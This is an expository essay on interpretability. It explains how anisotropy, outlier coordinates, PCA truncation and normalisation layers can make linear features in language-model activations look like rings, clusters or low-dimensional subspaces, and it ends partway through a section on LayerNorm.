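# Confounds in representation geometry: how anisotropy, normalisation and sparsity can mimic non-linear features

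## Directions, subspaces and curves in activation space

Representation geometry is the study of how a neural network arranges information in the numbers it computes between input and output. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for each token at each layer. A vision model does much the same with patches of an image. Each of these lists is called an activation. The numbers in an activation can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so researchers can study where the points for different inputs lie.

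Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to break trained networks into parts that humans can understand. By default, they assume that each property a network tracks, such as whether a text is in French, corresponds to one straight direction in activation space. They have also reported rings, curves, tight clusters and flat low-dimensional sheets, and have often read these as a sign that straight directions are not enough. But some of the same shapes can appear because activations share a large common offset, the network rescales every vector, or the analyst's tools favour certain arrangements. Each of these causes is a confound, meaning a simpler explanation that would produce the observed pattern without the claimed structure.

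### Activations and the tools for describing them

Real activations contain many numbers (768 in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model), but examples with two or three numbers are enough to show how the tools work.

Most current language models are transformers, which build up their activations by addition. Suppose a token enters as (1, 0). An attention layer, which moves information between tokens, adds (0, 2). A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately, adds (1, −1). The running total, now (2, 1), is the residual stream. Later layers receive only this total and read from it by taking dot products with their own weight vectors. For example, the weight vector (0, 1) gives 2×0 + 1×1 = 1. A dot product with a vector of length one measures how far an activation extends along that vector's direction, which is one reason to expect networks to store information as directions.

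Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles, or orthogonal) to 1 (same direction). The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have cosine similarity 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling either vector doesn't affect this value, but moving the origin can change it a lot. Subtracting (3, 3) from both vectors gives (0, 1) and (1, 0), which have cosine similarity 0.

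Covariance measures how coordinates vary together across many activations. For example, the four activations (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have mean zero, a variance of 2.5 in each coordinate, and a covariance of 1.5 between the two coordinates. Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the axes so that the first follows the direction of greatest variance, the second follows the greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Here the first axis is the diagonal through (1, 1), with variance 4, and the second is the diagonal through (1, −1), with variance 1. Keeping only the first component preserves 80% of the variance but loses the difference between (1, −1) and (−1, 1), since both project to zero. In higher dimensions, discarding components can change the apparent shape of the data. A plot of two principal components out of 768 can do this, just as a spiral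 staircase looks like a circle from directly above.

PCA can never return more directions than there are coordinates. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 vectors. An SAE approximates each activation x as

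x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a fixed offset, each d is an atom (a vector of length one from the learned dictionary), and the weights f make up the code. An encoder computes the code from x by a linear map followed by a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the weights, which pushes most weights to zero.

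Suppose a dictionary holds the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), and the activation is (3, 3). The first two atoms reconstruct it with weights of 3 each, for a penalty of 6. The diagonal atom can reconstruct it alone, and its weight and penalty are both 4.24. Both reconstructions are equally accurate, so the penalty would favour the diagonal even if the network kept two separate properties on the two axes. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

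### One direction per feature, and more features than dimensions

The default picture of activation space is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, and an input whose features have values x₁, x₂, … has the activation x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. The features themselves can be very complicated functions of the input, since only the step from feature values to activation has to be linear. The classic motivation is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

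A space of n dimensions holds at most n mutually orthogonal feature directions, but exponentially many *almost* orthogonal ones. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use the almost orthogonal directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. This causes interference, because reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active. If features are sparse, meaning that each one is rarely active, interference is rare and may be an acceptable trade-off.

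Elhage and colleagues showed this in a small network that had to represent five synthetic features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90% it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have cosine 0.31, so a feature with value 1 adds 0.31 to each neighbour's reading. The other two directions have cosine −0.81 with it, and a ReLU removes that negative contribution.

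The pentagon is a ring of five evenly spaced points, even though every feature in the model is a straight direction and nothing in the data is cyclic. The points form a ring because the model has no room to place them elsewhere. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives a general form of this constraint for a toy model of the same family. It counts the features that a layer of width m effectively represents, and finds that their vectors can be orthogonal if that number is at most m but must overlap if it is larger.

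How much overlap is tolerable depends on how the next layer recovers the features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation is the sum above. Linear accessibility is the further claim that each feature has a probe vector whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's value, up to a small error. If at most k of m features are active at once, a width of order k² log m is enough for both claims to hold. If recovery can be non-linear, order k log(m/k) is enough.

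Their analysis also shows that a high cosine between two feature directions does not refute linearity. Linear access requires feature i's probe to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' *representation* vectors, but those vectors need not be orthogonal to one another. If "cat" has direction (1, 0) and "happy" has direction (0.8, 0.6), their cosine is 0.8. The probe (1, −1.33) still gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1.67) does the reverse. Both features are therefore linear and can be read out exactly, although the longer probes amplify noise.

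Whether the hypothesis is true seems to depend on how strongly one states it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that the strong version, in which every feature is a clean, universal, separate direction, is almost certainly false for transformer language models. Many features, including sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, still behave approximately like directions over a useful range, in that probes find them and pushing activations along them changes the model's behaviour. However, *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which refusal and truthfulness occupy several dimensions.

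### Features that do not split

"Occupies several dimensions" is a weak claim on its own, since any two unrelated linear features together occupy a plane. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, wanted a definition that separates a true multi-dimensional feature from a bundle of simpler ones. For them a feature is a function that assigns a fixed number of coordinates to each input in some set, and it is active on that set. Now rotate and shift those coordinates in any way, and divide them into two groups, a and b. The feature is reducible if some choice of rotation, shift and division satisfies at least one of two conditions:

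- a and b are statistically independent, so that their joint distribution is the product of the separate ones: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of place names might be an example.
- The distribution is a mixture of two parts that never occur together, one of them confined to fewer dimensions. "Breed of dog" might be an example if each breed has its own axis, since an input that names a poodle is not at the same moment naming a beagle.

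If no choice works, the feature is irreducible. The standard example is a circle. Suppose an angle θ is uniformly distributed around the circle and stored as (cos θ, sin θ). The two coordinates have zero covariance and equal variance, so PCA can't distinguish them from two unrelated features of equal variance. But they are dependent, because sin θ must be 0 whenever cos θ is 1. Rotating the circle does not remove this dependence. Any straight line meets the circle in at most two points, so no appreciable share of the inputs lies on a lower-dimensional piece.

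The definition is harder to apply to a feature with only a few discrete values. A line through two corners of a heptagon contains two sevenths of its corners, so on a strict reading the second condition would make the heptagon, or any finite set of points, a mixture. In practice, Engels and colleagues use graded scores. Their separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all splits (mutual information is zero when two variables are independent). Their ε-mixture index is the largest share of active points that fits inside a thin band around some line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index, but the mixture index of an ideal heptagon can't fall below two sevenths, or about 0.29. This is part of why it matters whether any points lie between the days on a weekday ring.

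Another limitation, which Engels and colleagues acknowledge, is that the definition is purely statistical and involves no intervention on the network. The probabilities come from the text, so a feature that splits on one corpus may not split on another where two properties depend on each other differently, even though the network's weights are the same.

A multi-dimensional feature can still be linear. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah acknowledges that the earlier definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* combined two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considers the second more important, and says it requires that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature makes it more intense. A ring can meet both conditions. Each point on it then lies on a ray from the origin, the ring at different intensities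 forms a cone, and a change of angle changes the meaning. Engels and colleagues agree, and describe their rings as linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Under their revised superposition hypothesis, activations are still sums of nearly orthogonal parts, but each irreducible feature occupies a small subspace instead of a single direction.

Much of the dispute is about what to count as the basic unit. Olah thinks that most interpretability work could adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change, but that a failure of addition or scaling would reopen a huge number of questions.

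### The patterns that count as evidence

Four kinds of observation carry most of the weight in arguments for richer structure.

- High coherence. Some groups of dictionary atoms have large cosines with one another, where the simplest version of superposition would have them nearly orthogonal. Engels and colleagues give a reason to care. If an irreducible plane exists, rebuilding its points from two atoms costs more penalty than using one, so an SAE will tend to scatter many atoms across the plane, and those atoms will align.
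- Low-dimensional subspaces. The atoms in a group, or the activations for a family of related concepts, fit inside two or three dimensions when there was room for many more.
- Block structure. Put related features next to each other, draw the matrix of their pairwise cosines (or of how often they are active together), and bright squares appear along the diagonal. It is natural to read each square as one multi-dimensional feature.
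- Rings and curves. Activations trace an ordered path as some quantity changes. The best-known cases are the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

Some researchers think such patterns call for new theory, and their argument is worth spelling out. Imagine handing a colleague a perfect list of a layer's features, with a description of each and its value on every input. If superposition were the whole story, the colleague could rebuild the layer by giving each feature any direction nearly orthogonal to the others. But the rebuilt layer would have lost the calendar order of the weekdays. It would also have lost the broader tendency of related features to sit near one another, and with it, presumably, something that later layers rely on. On this view superposition needs a companion theory of where the directions go, or perhaps a successor that explains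 both the placement and the success of SAEs. (It could also turn out that each ring and cluster needs its own bespoke story.)

One reply is that the list should include the correlations between features. This is a larger concession than it seems, because the full table of dot products between the directions determines their entire arrangement up to an overall rotation. Another reply is that the placement of features needs explaining, but the explanation might be an ordinary fact about text. Sentences about Monday resemble sentences about Tuesday more than they resemble sentences about volcanoes, and any code that preserves resemblance will contain clusters.

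### Three questions about any pattern

Much of the disagreement becomes easier to follow after separating three questions that papers often merge.

A pattern in a published plot may come from the measurement rather than the activations, because several steps usually lie between a layer and the plot. For the GPT-2 rings, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE atoms by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and chose the principal components that showed the circle most clearly, usually the second and third. The obvious check is to run plain PCA on the raw activations, and this also gives circles for weekday and month prompts in two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Good SAE scores offer less assurance than they seem to. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random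 starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

A shortage of dimensions caused the pentagon in the toy network's weights. The pentagon was really there, so checking the measurement would not have removed it. Someone who saw the plot without knowing the set-up might well have guessed that it showed a cyclic variable with five values. Only a comparison with data or models that lack such a variable could correct that guess.

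Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a six-level scale, from its mere presence in an activation to an explanation of the network's computation. They point out that a network may not use a feature even if we can describe it well in words. GPT-2, for example, has the weekday ring, yet it solved only 8 of 49 problems of the form "two days from Monday is". To show that a network uses a feature, one has to change the activation and watch the output. Even then, one can ask which part of the pattern affected the output, as *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) does for the arcs between the days.

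Answering one of these questions settles very little about the others. A ring of weekdays could be visible in raw activations and get its shape from neighbouring days appearing in similar sentences, and the model could still rely on it to count forward from Monday. If we found this simple cause, the ring would still be real, but it would no longer be evidence that the network needed a special non-linear feature to produce it.

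## How a shared offset and a few large dimensions distort similarity and dimension

The activations of a trained network are rarely spread evenly around the origin. Researchers call this anisotropy, and they use the word for two conditions that can occur separately. In the first, all the activations share a large offset, so the whole cloud of points sits far from the origin and unrelated activations look alike. In the second, the cloud is much longer in a few directions than in the rest, often because one coordinate takes very large values. Such a coordinate can make a cloud with hundreds of dimensions look like a line or a flat sheet.

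### Why unrelated activations have a high cosine

Write an activation as x = μ + δ, where μ is the mean over all inputs and δ is this input's deviation from the mean. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the deviations. Its trace, tr Σ, is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates, and it equals the average squared length of δ. Now take two unrelated inputs with deviations δ and δ′. Their dot product is

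(μ + δ)·(μ + δ′) = |μ|² + μ·δ + μ·δ′ + δ·δ′

The last three terms average to zero, because deviations average to zero and the two inputs have nothing to do with each other. That leaves |μ|². The squared length of an activation averages |μ|² + tr Σ by the same reasoning. If most activations have about the same length, then

expected cosine ≈ |μ|² / (|μ|² + tr Σ)

Suppose |μ| = 3 and the total variance is 1. The expected cosine is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, so a sentence about tax law and one about penguins would score about 0.9 despite sharing no meaning.

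Related sentences would not score much higher. If two deviations of length 1 have cosine c with each other and both are orthogonal to μ, the cosine between the full vectors is 0.9 + 0.1c. This is 1 when the deviations point the same way, 0.9 when they are orthogonal and 0.8 when they point in opposite directions. The offset therefore narrows the range of cosines to a tenth of its original width, from −1 to 1 down to 0.8 to 1, but doesn't change the order of the pairs.

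Real activations seem to follow the formula fairly well. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 between random pairs in StarEncoder, a model of program code, and a "mean-norm ratio" of 0.97 to 0.99. If that ratio is the length of the mean activation divided by the typical length, the cosine under the formula is its square, which is also 0.94 to 0.98.

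The formula assumes that token vectors have similar lengths, and it can fail when they don't. Suppose one token in a thousand has a vector of length 3,000 in some other direction, and the rest are unchanged. The total variance rises to about 9,000 and the formula now predicts a cosine of about 0.002, even though almost every pair of tokens still has a cosine of 0.9. Many language models produce such long vectors, often for tokens at the very start of the text.

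### How large the offset is in trained networks

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy in the early language models BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), it persisted across their layers. Newer measurements vary widely. The formula converts each measured cosine into the length of the offset relative to a typical deviation, √(cos/(1 − cos)).

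*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a base and an instruction-tuned version from each of six families. The average cosine between a model's activations for twenty short neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday," ranged from 0.491 in the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B to 0.997 in the base Gemma-3 1B. The shared offset is therefore about as long as a typical deviation from it in the Mistral model, and about 18 times as long in the Gemma model. Wider models tended to have lower average cosines (rank correlation −0.88).

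Two things could have inflated these numbers. All twenty sentences are short declarative statements, so some of the similarity may come from their shared form. Gemma's activations also became numerically unstable in the deeper half of the network at the 16-bit precision Jeong used. The 0.997 comes from a layer before the instability, but Jeong does not settle how much of it is a precision artefact.

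Mamba, a non-transformer architecture that reads text by updating a running state instead of using attention, gives a more extreme value. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, took the final state of a frozen 130-million-parameter Mamba for different sentences and found an average cosine of 0.9999 over 1,000 pairs, which implies an offset about 100 times as long as a typical deviation. The first eight coordinates of the states for "The cat sat on the mat" and for a sentence about quantum entanglement differ only around the fourth decimal place.

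Wagh and Singh then trained a small classifier on these states to judge whether sentences were grammatical. It put all 1,043 test sentences in one class, including the 322 that belonged in the other. They conclude that the states are effectively constant, so a classifier has nothing to learn from them. This seems too strong, because a classifier on the same kind of state reached 79% accuracy on their two-way sentiment test, though only in a single run. The tiny differences between states must therefore hold some information. Wagh and Singh did not try subtracting the mean, and their classifier first normalises each vector separately, which would leave a shared offset in place.

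It is also unclear how far the problem extends beyond the raw state. Wagh and Singh report that sentence vectors made by averaging Mamba's token outputs have a mean cosine similarity of 0.9966 on one set of sentences and 0.453 on another.

Cosine similarity can still rank pairs usefully when the average cosine is high. Wagh and Singh used RoBERTa, an older transformer of similar size, as a reference. When they represented sentences by its summary token, the mean cosine was 0.9985, but the similarity scores still had a rank correlation of 0.532 with human judgements, against 0.236 for Mamba's averaged outputs. In *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025) searched 1,000 Spanish recordings for the ten that contained a given spoken word, using cosines between activations of the speech model XLSR-53. At the model's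 best layer, 54.7% of the top ten results were correct, compared with 16.8% for a standard set of acoustic measurements. A cosine of 0.9 therefore needs to be compared with the cosines of random pairs before it can be taken as evidence that two inputs are related.

### How one coordinate can pass for a subspace

Average cosine similarity is almost useless for judging how many dimensions a cloud of representations fills. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) report an average cosine of 0.99 for both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, but PCA needs 3,477 components to cover 98% of the variance in OPT and only 2 in Qwen.

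The participation ratio is a common measure of the effective number of dimensions. If p₁, p₂, … are the shares of the total variance along the principal components, it equals 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …). It is d when d components have equal shares of the variance, and 1 when one component has all of it. Analysts normally compute it on centred data. Without centring, the mean direction dominates the result, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes.

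Suppose one coordinate has 59% of the variance. The first principal component has at least as much variance as any single coordinate, so p₁ is at least 0.59. The sum of squares is then at least 0.59² ≈ 0.35, so the participation ratio can't exceed about 2.9, even if the other 41% is spread evenly over thousands of coordinates. An analyst who saw 2.9 could easily report a three-dimensional subspace when the data contain one coordinate with high variance and thousands with low variance.

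Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called such coordinates rogue dimensions and showed that a few of them can also dominate cosine similarity. For example, (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999, although they are orthogonal in the last two coordinates. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds outlier dimensions in every transformer it examines. It counts a coordinate as an outlier if its typical size exceeds 15 times the median at some layer. At most 1% of the coordinates in each model meet this threshold.

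The 59% is a measurement from Qwen2.5-7B. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, compared three models before and after standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

| Model | Largest coordinate's share of variance | Cap this puts on the participation ratio | Measured, raw | Measured, standardised |
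|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 2.9 | 1.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 9.8 | 1.5 | 89 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.4% | none in practice | 43 | 94 |

The raw values for Qwen and Llama are well below their caps. If the shares and the ratios describe the same activations, other large coordinates must vary in step with the largest one and form a single direction with it. In the same raw data, Qwen's directions for "ethics" and "moral", which Reblitz-Richardson extracted from different datasets, had a cosine of 0.90, but much of that apparent similarity came from the outlier coordinates.

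How much outliers matter depends heavily on the model and on which tokens are sampled. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the middle layers of ten language models on Wikipedia text and found that the first principal component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. When they left out the first token of each document, this share fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Whether the first token is included may explain why *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) places Llama-3-8B among the models that need hundreds of components, while Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose activations reach about 8,000, needs one or two.

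Other samples show milder outliers. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), which used tokens from 100 instruction prompts, the largest coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average and at most 17%. Those shares would cap the participation ratio at about 123 and 35 respectively, which is too high to affect most conclusions. Outliers also occur outside text. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) found that a few coordinates held most of the variance in the image generator FLUX.1, and the paper's SAEs trained without normalisation ended up with fewer than 1,000 working atoms.

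Sometimes the dominant direction just tracks activation length. At layer 12 of the model in *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), the first component explained 92.2% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.99995 with activation length, so a scatter plot of the raw data would mostly have shown differences in length. Rescaling every activation to length one reduced the first component's share to 26.1%.

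Standardisation doesn't remove every low participation ratio. Reblitz-Richardson also looked at the control token at the end of a chat prompt, just before the model's reply. There the three models had ratios of about 9 to 15, which rose only to between 13 and 20 after standardisation. OLMo's largest coordinate at that position accounted for only 0.2% of the variance, so an outlier can't explain the low ratio. The activations do vary in few directions there, perhaps partly because the token is the same in every prompt.

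### Information outside the high-variance directions

Principal components that explain little variance can still matter to a model's predictions, so an analyst who keeps only the top components may discard information the model uses. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports a participation ratio of 1.4 for GPT-2's final layer. Yet keeping only the top 32 components, which capture 99% of the variance, raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 29.3 to 269.

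Holmström and colleagues found the same problem in a published method for measuring how much a multilingual model shares representations between languages. The method runs PCA on the activations, keeps enough components to explain 98% of the variance, and fits a cluster to each language. It then counts the tokens that fit another language's cluster better than their own. A high count is supposed to mean that the languages share one space.

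Holmström and colleagues applied this method and three others to 21 base models from five families, using 1,012 parallel sentences in ten languages. Every model with a high score had only two components left after the PCA step, whether its activations had 1,024 coordinates or 5,120. They then trained classifiers to identify the language of an activation. The classifiers did no better than chance using the two remaining components, but were right 96% to 99% of the time using the discarded directions. The languages had looked mixed because the PCA step removed the directions that distinguished them.

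The method also failed in the opposite direction, giving a low score to a model that transfers well between languages. XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model whose variance is spread over more than a thousand components, scored 0.03, the same as the mostly English OPT-6.7B. Yet after training on English examples, XGLM did better than OPT on tasks in other languages (0.55 against 0.41). It did almost as well as BLOOM-7.1B (0.60), which the method had scored at 0.79.

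A measure based on each token's five nearest neighbours in the full space tracked this transfer between languages much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Subtracting the mean first changed its scores by only 0.003 on average, so the offset was not the main problem in this comparison. Holmström and colleagues blame the shared offset for the poor performance of another measure, centred kernel alignment, which compares the pattern of distances in two sets of activations. That seems wrong as stated, because centred kernel alignment subtracts the mean before comparing them. A pure offset therefore can't inflate its scores, although a few high-variance directions can.

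### The dispute over causes

Nobody has settled why networks become anisotropic. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) review the main explanations in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* and add their own.

Gao and colleagues argued in 2019 that training causes anisotropy by driving the vectors of rare tokens into a narrow cone. A language model learns by raising the score of the correct next token and lowering the scores of all the others. Rare tokens are almost never correct, so training keeps pushing their vectors in the same direction. The argument applies best to token embeddings in models that use the same vectors for input and output, and less well to the middle layers, where much of the disputed geometry has been found.

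Token frequency may also affect how far embeddings move during training. Bernas and colleagues followed embeddings through the saved checkpoints of several models and found that frequent tokens moved less than rare ones in models that predict the next token, with a correlation of about −0.5 between frequency and movement. The correlation was about −0.2 and 0.1 in the two EuroBERT models, which learn by filling in masked words from deliberately balanced languages. This difference fits a role for frequency, although the two kinds of model also differ in their training task.

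Godey and colleagues (2024) argue that anisotropy is inherent to self-attention. If so, better data or a different training objective would not remove it. But attention can't be the only cause, though it might be enough on its own, because Mamba has no attention and its raw states are the most anisotropic of those above. Wagh and Singh suspect that Mamba's anisotropy comes from its slowly decaying state and the shared matrix that writes into it, but they did not test this.

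Bernas and colleagues argue that anisotropy arises partly because syntax favours a low-dimensional, nearly flat arrangement of representations, and training strengthens the flat directions more than the curved ones. To test this, they ran PCA on early activations from ten models and measured how much of the training gradient fell along the resulting directions. Early in training, these directions often received at least ten times more gradient than others. However, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of an error signal and the layer's input, so directions in which the input varies a lot tend to receive larger gradients anyway. The experiment supports a feedback loop in which anisotropy sustains itself, but it doesn't show that syntax started the loop, because the test doesn't identify the directions as syntactic.

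Outlier dimensions seem to have a more specific origin. Attention weights normally sum to one, so an attention head with nothing relevant to move still has to put its weight somewhere, usually on the first token. Delisle and Tan review work that traces the huge values to early MLP layers that mark such tokens. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) offers some support. In its baseline model, a single coordinate came to dominate the first token's activation, but this did not happen in a version with sigmoid attention, whose weights need not sum to one.

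Some researchers doubt that anisotropy is a defect, partly because it can reflect clusters in the activations. If activations form two tight groups at +5 and −5 along some direction, the variance along that direction is about 25, and spreading the variance evenly across directions would destroy the groups. Bernas and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Rudman and Eickhoff that preserving or increasing anisotropy during training can improve performance. In Holmström and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 had the best transfer between languages and also the most extreme anisotropy. These model families differ in many other ways, so the comparison shows only that anisotropy is compatible with good performance.

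Outliers may also serve a function. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) proposes that a network uses them to rescale the other coordinates. Normalisation layers divide an activation by its overall size, so making one coordinate larger makes all the others smaller. If an outlier's magnitude is 90% of the activation's length, the combined length of the other coordinates after normalisation is √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44 of what it would be without the outlier. If the proposal is right, an analyst who deletes the outlier as noise is describing activations that the next layer doesn't receive.

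### What the standard corrections repair and delete

Centring removes the offset by subtracting the mean activation. In the example with |μ| = 3, this lowers the expected cosine of unrelated pairs from 0.9 to about 0. Centring has no effect on the participation ratio or PCA, which already use deviations from the mean. Other confounds can remain after centring. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* centres all its later comparisons, but the apparent closeness of each programming language to English still had an absolute correlation of up to 0.96 with the average length of the code.

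Centring removes whatever all the inputs have in common, which depends on the inputs the analyst chose. Jeong subtracted the mean of 21 emotion categories, which keeps the differences between emotions but removes anything that passages about emotion share. Subtracting a separate mean for each language would remove much of the information about which language a text is in.

The choice of tokens used to compute the mean also matters. In the earlier example, one token in a thousand has length 3,000. These long tokens shift the mean by 3 units in their own direction, where ordinary tokens had no component. Centring then removes the old offset of 3 from every ordinary token but adds an offset of −3 along the long tokens' direction, so the typical cosine is still 0.9. Leaving the long tokens out when computing the mean avoids this problem.

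Standardisation deals with outlier coordinates, as the rise from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen shows. Reblitz-Richardson recommends estimating the standard deviations from tokens in the same format and position, without the first-token outliers, and checking that conclusions also hold when one instead removes every coordinate with more than 5% of the variance. The cost is that standardisation discards the relative sizes of the coordinates. A coordinate that contains only faint noise gets the same weight as one that later layers depend on. Shapes change too. Points on the long ellipse (10 cos θ, sin θ) land on a perfect circle after standardisation, which matters to anyone counting rings. (Whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates, and can reshape the data even more.)

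Removing the top principal components works even when the dominant direction is a mixture of coordinates. Mu and Viswanath proposed this method in 2018 for word embeddings, whose top components mostly reflected word frequency. Delisle and Tan show that it can also fix a problem in SAEs. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component, which held about 99.9% of the total.

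The same component made the SAEs' atoms unstable, because many sets of atoms can add up to one direction and each training run found a different set. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 atoms that mattered most to the model's predictions had no counterpart in a second run. Delisle and Tan therefore trained SAEs on activations without the first component and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 atoms that recurred between runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

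Adding the component back is important because the network may depend on it. An analyst who only deletes it assumes that it contains nothing relevant. That is correct if the component is an outlier or a record of word frequency, but it could instead be the strongest real feature in the data.

Some researchers correct the similarities rather than the activations. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) estimates a baseline for each model, the average cosine between unrelated questions, and subtracts it from the measured similarities. This baseline exceeds 0.90 in several Qwen models. Dividing the result by one minus the baseline returns the maximum to 1. In the earlier example, a cosine of 0.95 becomes (0.95 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5, which is the cosine between the two deviations. This makes average *levels* of similarity easier to compare across models.

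This correction doesn't help when comparing the *pattern* of similarities in two models, as Jeong points out. Jeong listed the cosines between all 210 pairs of emotions in each model and computed the correlation between the two lists. Subtracting a constant from one list and dividing by a positive constant can't change this correlation. The values 0.91, 0.93 and 0.97 might become 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, but their order stays the same, so a rank correlation does too. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation is also unaffected, because it already subtracts each list's mean and divides by its spread. Any linear correction applied to each model's list separately has the same limitation, however much the models differ in anisotropy.

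Subtracting a shared offset from the activations can change which of them are most similar. Suppose the offset is (10, 0) and three activations are a = (10, 1), b = (10, −0.2) and c = (10, 3). Before subtraction, a has a higher cosine similarity with b (0.993) than with c (0.982). After subtraction, a points in the opposite direction to b and the same direction as c, so it is now more similar to c.

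Jeong used this argument to explain an odd result. Among the instruction-tuned models of the other five families, the lists of emotion similarities correlated at 0.74 to 0.92, but the base Gemma-3 1B correlated at only about 0.2 with every other model. Jeong attributes this to Gemma's anisotropy of 0.997, and recommends treating similarities from any model above about 0.95 as unreliable. But the 0.997 was measured on raw activations for neutral sentences, and Jeong centred the emotion vectors before computing their cosines, so a shared offset should have had little effect on the comparison. An outlier coordinate is a more plausible cause, because centring doesn't remove it and it pushes the cosines between centred vectors towards +1 or −1. That would fit Jeong's finding that Gemma's emotion similarities had the widest spread of all twelve models. Numerical noise could also be responsible.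 Repeating the comparison on standardised activations at higher precision would help to distinguish these two explanations.

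## How normalisation layers bend linear features

Whether or not an analyst centres or standardises activations, a transformer rescales them in its normalisation layers. These layers give every vector the same length and then apply a learned adjustment, mainly to keep training stable. Dividing a vector by its length is a non-linear operation that can turn a straight line into an arc. A plot of a normalisation layer's output can therefore show a curve even if the feature was a straight direction when it entered the layer. Trigonometry gives the size of the bend, which is very small for most features.

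### What LayerNorm and RMSNorm do to a vector

The two common kinds of normalisation layer are LayerNorm and RMSNorm. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, splits LayerNorm into four steps. For the activation (5, 5, 1, 1), they work as follows:

1. Subtract the average of the coordinates, here 3, from each coordinate. This gives (2, 2, −2, −2). The coordinates now add up to zero, so the vector lies in a hyperplane (a flat space with one dimension fewer) at right angles to (1, 1, 1, 1).
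2. Divide by σ, the standard deviation of the coordinates, here 2. This gives (1, 1, −1, −1), which has length √4 = 2. With d coordinates the length is always √d.
3. Multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain. Gains of (2, 1, 1, 1) give (2, 1, −1, −1).
4. Add a learned shift. A shift of (0, 0, 0, 1) gives (2, 1, −1, 0).

The gain and shift are the same for every activation, while each activation has its own average and σ. The activation (4, 4, 2, 2) also has average 3, but its σ is 1, so it too becomes (1, 1, −1, −1) after step 2. The gain and shift cannot recover the lost average and σ, as Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) point out in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*.

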